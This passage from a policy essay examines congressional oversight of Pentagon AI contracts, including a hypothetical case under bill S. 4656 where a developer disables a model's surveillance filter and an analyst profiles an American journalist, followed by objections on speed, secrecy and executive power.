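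No complete agreement for classified use was publicly available in early December, so any Pentagon reply to the July letter had not made the contracts public. By then The Intercept had sued for the earlier agreements and obtained redacted copies. The Intercept, which had a legal right to documents, therefore made more contract text public than a senator on the responsible committee did by asking.

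Warren could not force an answer because she was in the minority and could not issue a subpoena herself. From January, a Democratic committee majority could demand the contracts or withhold money until the Pentagon produced them. Under President Trump's November order, the White House would hear immediately of any request to a supplier.

### Parliaments outside the United States

Italy's intelligence committee searched two agencies' spyware logs for a journalist's phone number, which is the closest foreign example of the review that AI exemptions need. No parliament outside the United States appears to have published a similar investigation of a commercial AI model. A House of Lords committee examined AI in weapon systems in 2023, but it studied British policy rather than what a ministry had asked a particular model to do.

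The difference probably has more to do with evidence than with legal powers. A parliament that wanted to investigate AI profiling would usually not know whom or what to ask about, because it would have no warning like WhatsApp's.

### An invented exemption under S. 4656

Suppose S. 4656 had passed as written and its rules were in force. The Pentagon wants a model that can help one military command choose targets overseas, and the developer agrees to loosen the safeguards. An analyst later uses the model on the journalist, who in this example is an American living in Ohio.

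| Date | Event | What the bill requires | Where accountability could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The Pentagon and the developer agree to switch off the surveillance filter for 40 analysts on a sealed classified network | An incident-reporting clause in the contract | Nobody has to tell Congress about the filter |
| 1 April | An under secretary approves the system | Testing, legal review and logs | The same official may have negotiated the exemption |
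| 10 April | The Pentagon notifies the armed services committees, 15 days before first use | A description of the mission and key safeguards | No notice is due if the Pentagon has already deployed another system in this category |
| 12 June | The analyst builds a profile of the journalist from purchased travel records | A ban on such profiles, with exceptions | The analyst cites a counterintelligence threat, and nobody has to check |
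| 15 August | A colleague reports the analyst to the inspector general | Logs good enough for an investigation | Nobody has to tell Congress or the journalist |

The outcome depends heavily on how the command describes the project. If it had described the system as a tool for general foreign intelligence analysis, the use might not have counted as high-consequence, and the Pentagon could have skipped the approval and the notice. The 2026 act would not require an assessment either, because 40 users is below the threshold of 500.

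The bill would help most in August, when the inspector general could read the log entry and ask what specific, credible threat the journalist posed to the Pentagon. If the only evidence was a few conversations with a foreign official, the analyst would probably have broken the law. The Pentagon had also approved the system for targeting overseas, but analysing people in the United States is a separate category that needs its own approval. Under an "all lawful uses" contract and current law, the inspector general would have much less to rely on.

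The developer would probably never learn of the profile. Even if it did, the bill would not clearly require it to report the analyst, because the listed incidents are mostly thefts, tampering, security flaws and dangerous model behaviour. The secretary could still decide that Congress needed to know, but would be reporting a failure in the secretary's own department.

If the inspector general confirmed the misuse, any punishment would have to come from Pentagon discipline or another law. The journalist could not challenge a profile that nobody had disclosed. The bill would fix much of this if it also required a notice whenever a supplier agrees to weaken a safeguard and had the inspector general check a sample of the logs without waiting for a complaint.

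### Objections on speed, secrecy and executive power

Hegseth says in his AI strategy memo that "speed wins", and realistic testing for lethal targeting could easily take longer than the memo's 30-day target for new models. If an adversary is using a better model, the delay does real harm. But mistakes can also do harm, as the false report about the Chinese ship showed.

The speed objection is much weaker against notices, because the 15-day wait would apply once for each category of use, and in an emergency the Pentagon could deploy first and explain within 48 hours. Congress also took speed into account in Section 1513 of the 2026 act, which requires the Pentagon to write security rules for AI contractors and to weigh the rules' benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

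A notice about a secret system could help an enemy if it leaked, especially if it listed the system's weaknesses. Congress already handles this risk by receiving secret reports in closed session, and under section 1061 the Pentagon can put sensitive details in an annex. Secrecy may cause more trouble for the overseers, because committee members who received a secret notice about a weakened safeguard might be unable to discuss it in public, just as members could not publicly discuss the NSA's phone-records programme.

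The executive-power objection is strongest against the proposed rules on weapons. A president could argue that the commander in chief must be free to choose how to fight. But the Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces and control their funding, so a general limit on a type of weapon has a firmer legal basis than an order about a particular battle. Gillibrand's joint resolution would go to the president for signature, which avoids the problem that led the Supreme Court to strike down vetoes by Congress alone in 1983.

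In practice, Congress may also fail to vote. The bill limits each committee to 20 days and Senate debate to 10 hours, but it has no equivalent fast track for a House floor vote. An unrelated dispute in the House could therefore delay a useful weapon indefinitely, as one delayed the 2027 authorization act.

Notice rules avoid that risk, but they work only if the secretary takes them seriously and the committees object to an inadequate notice. Neither happened with Hegseth's letters to Congress about Anthropic.
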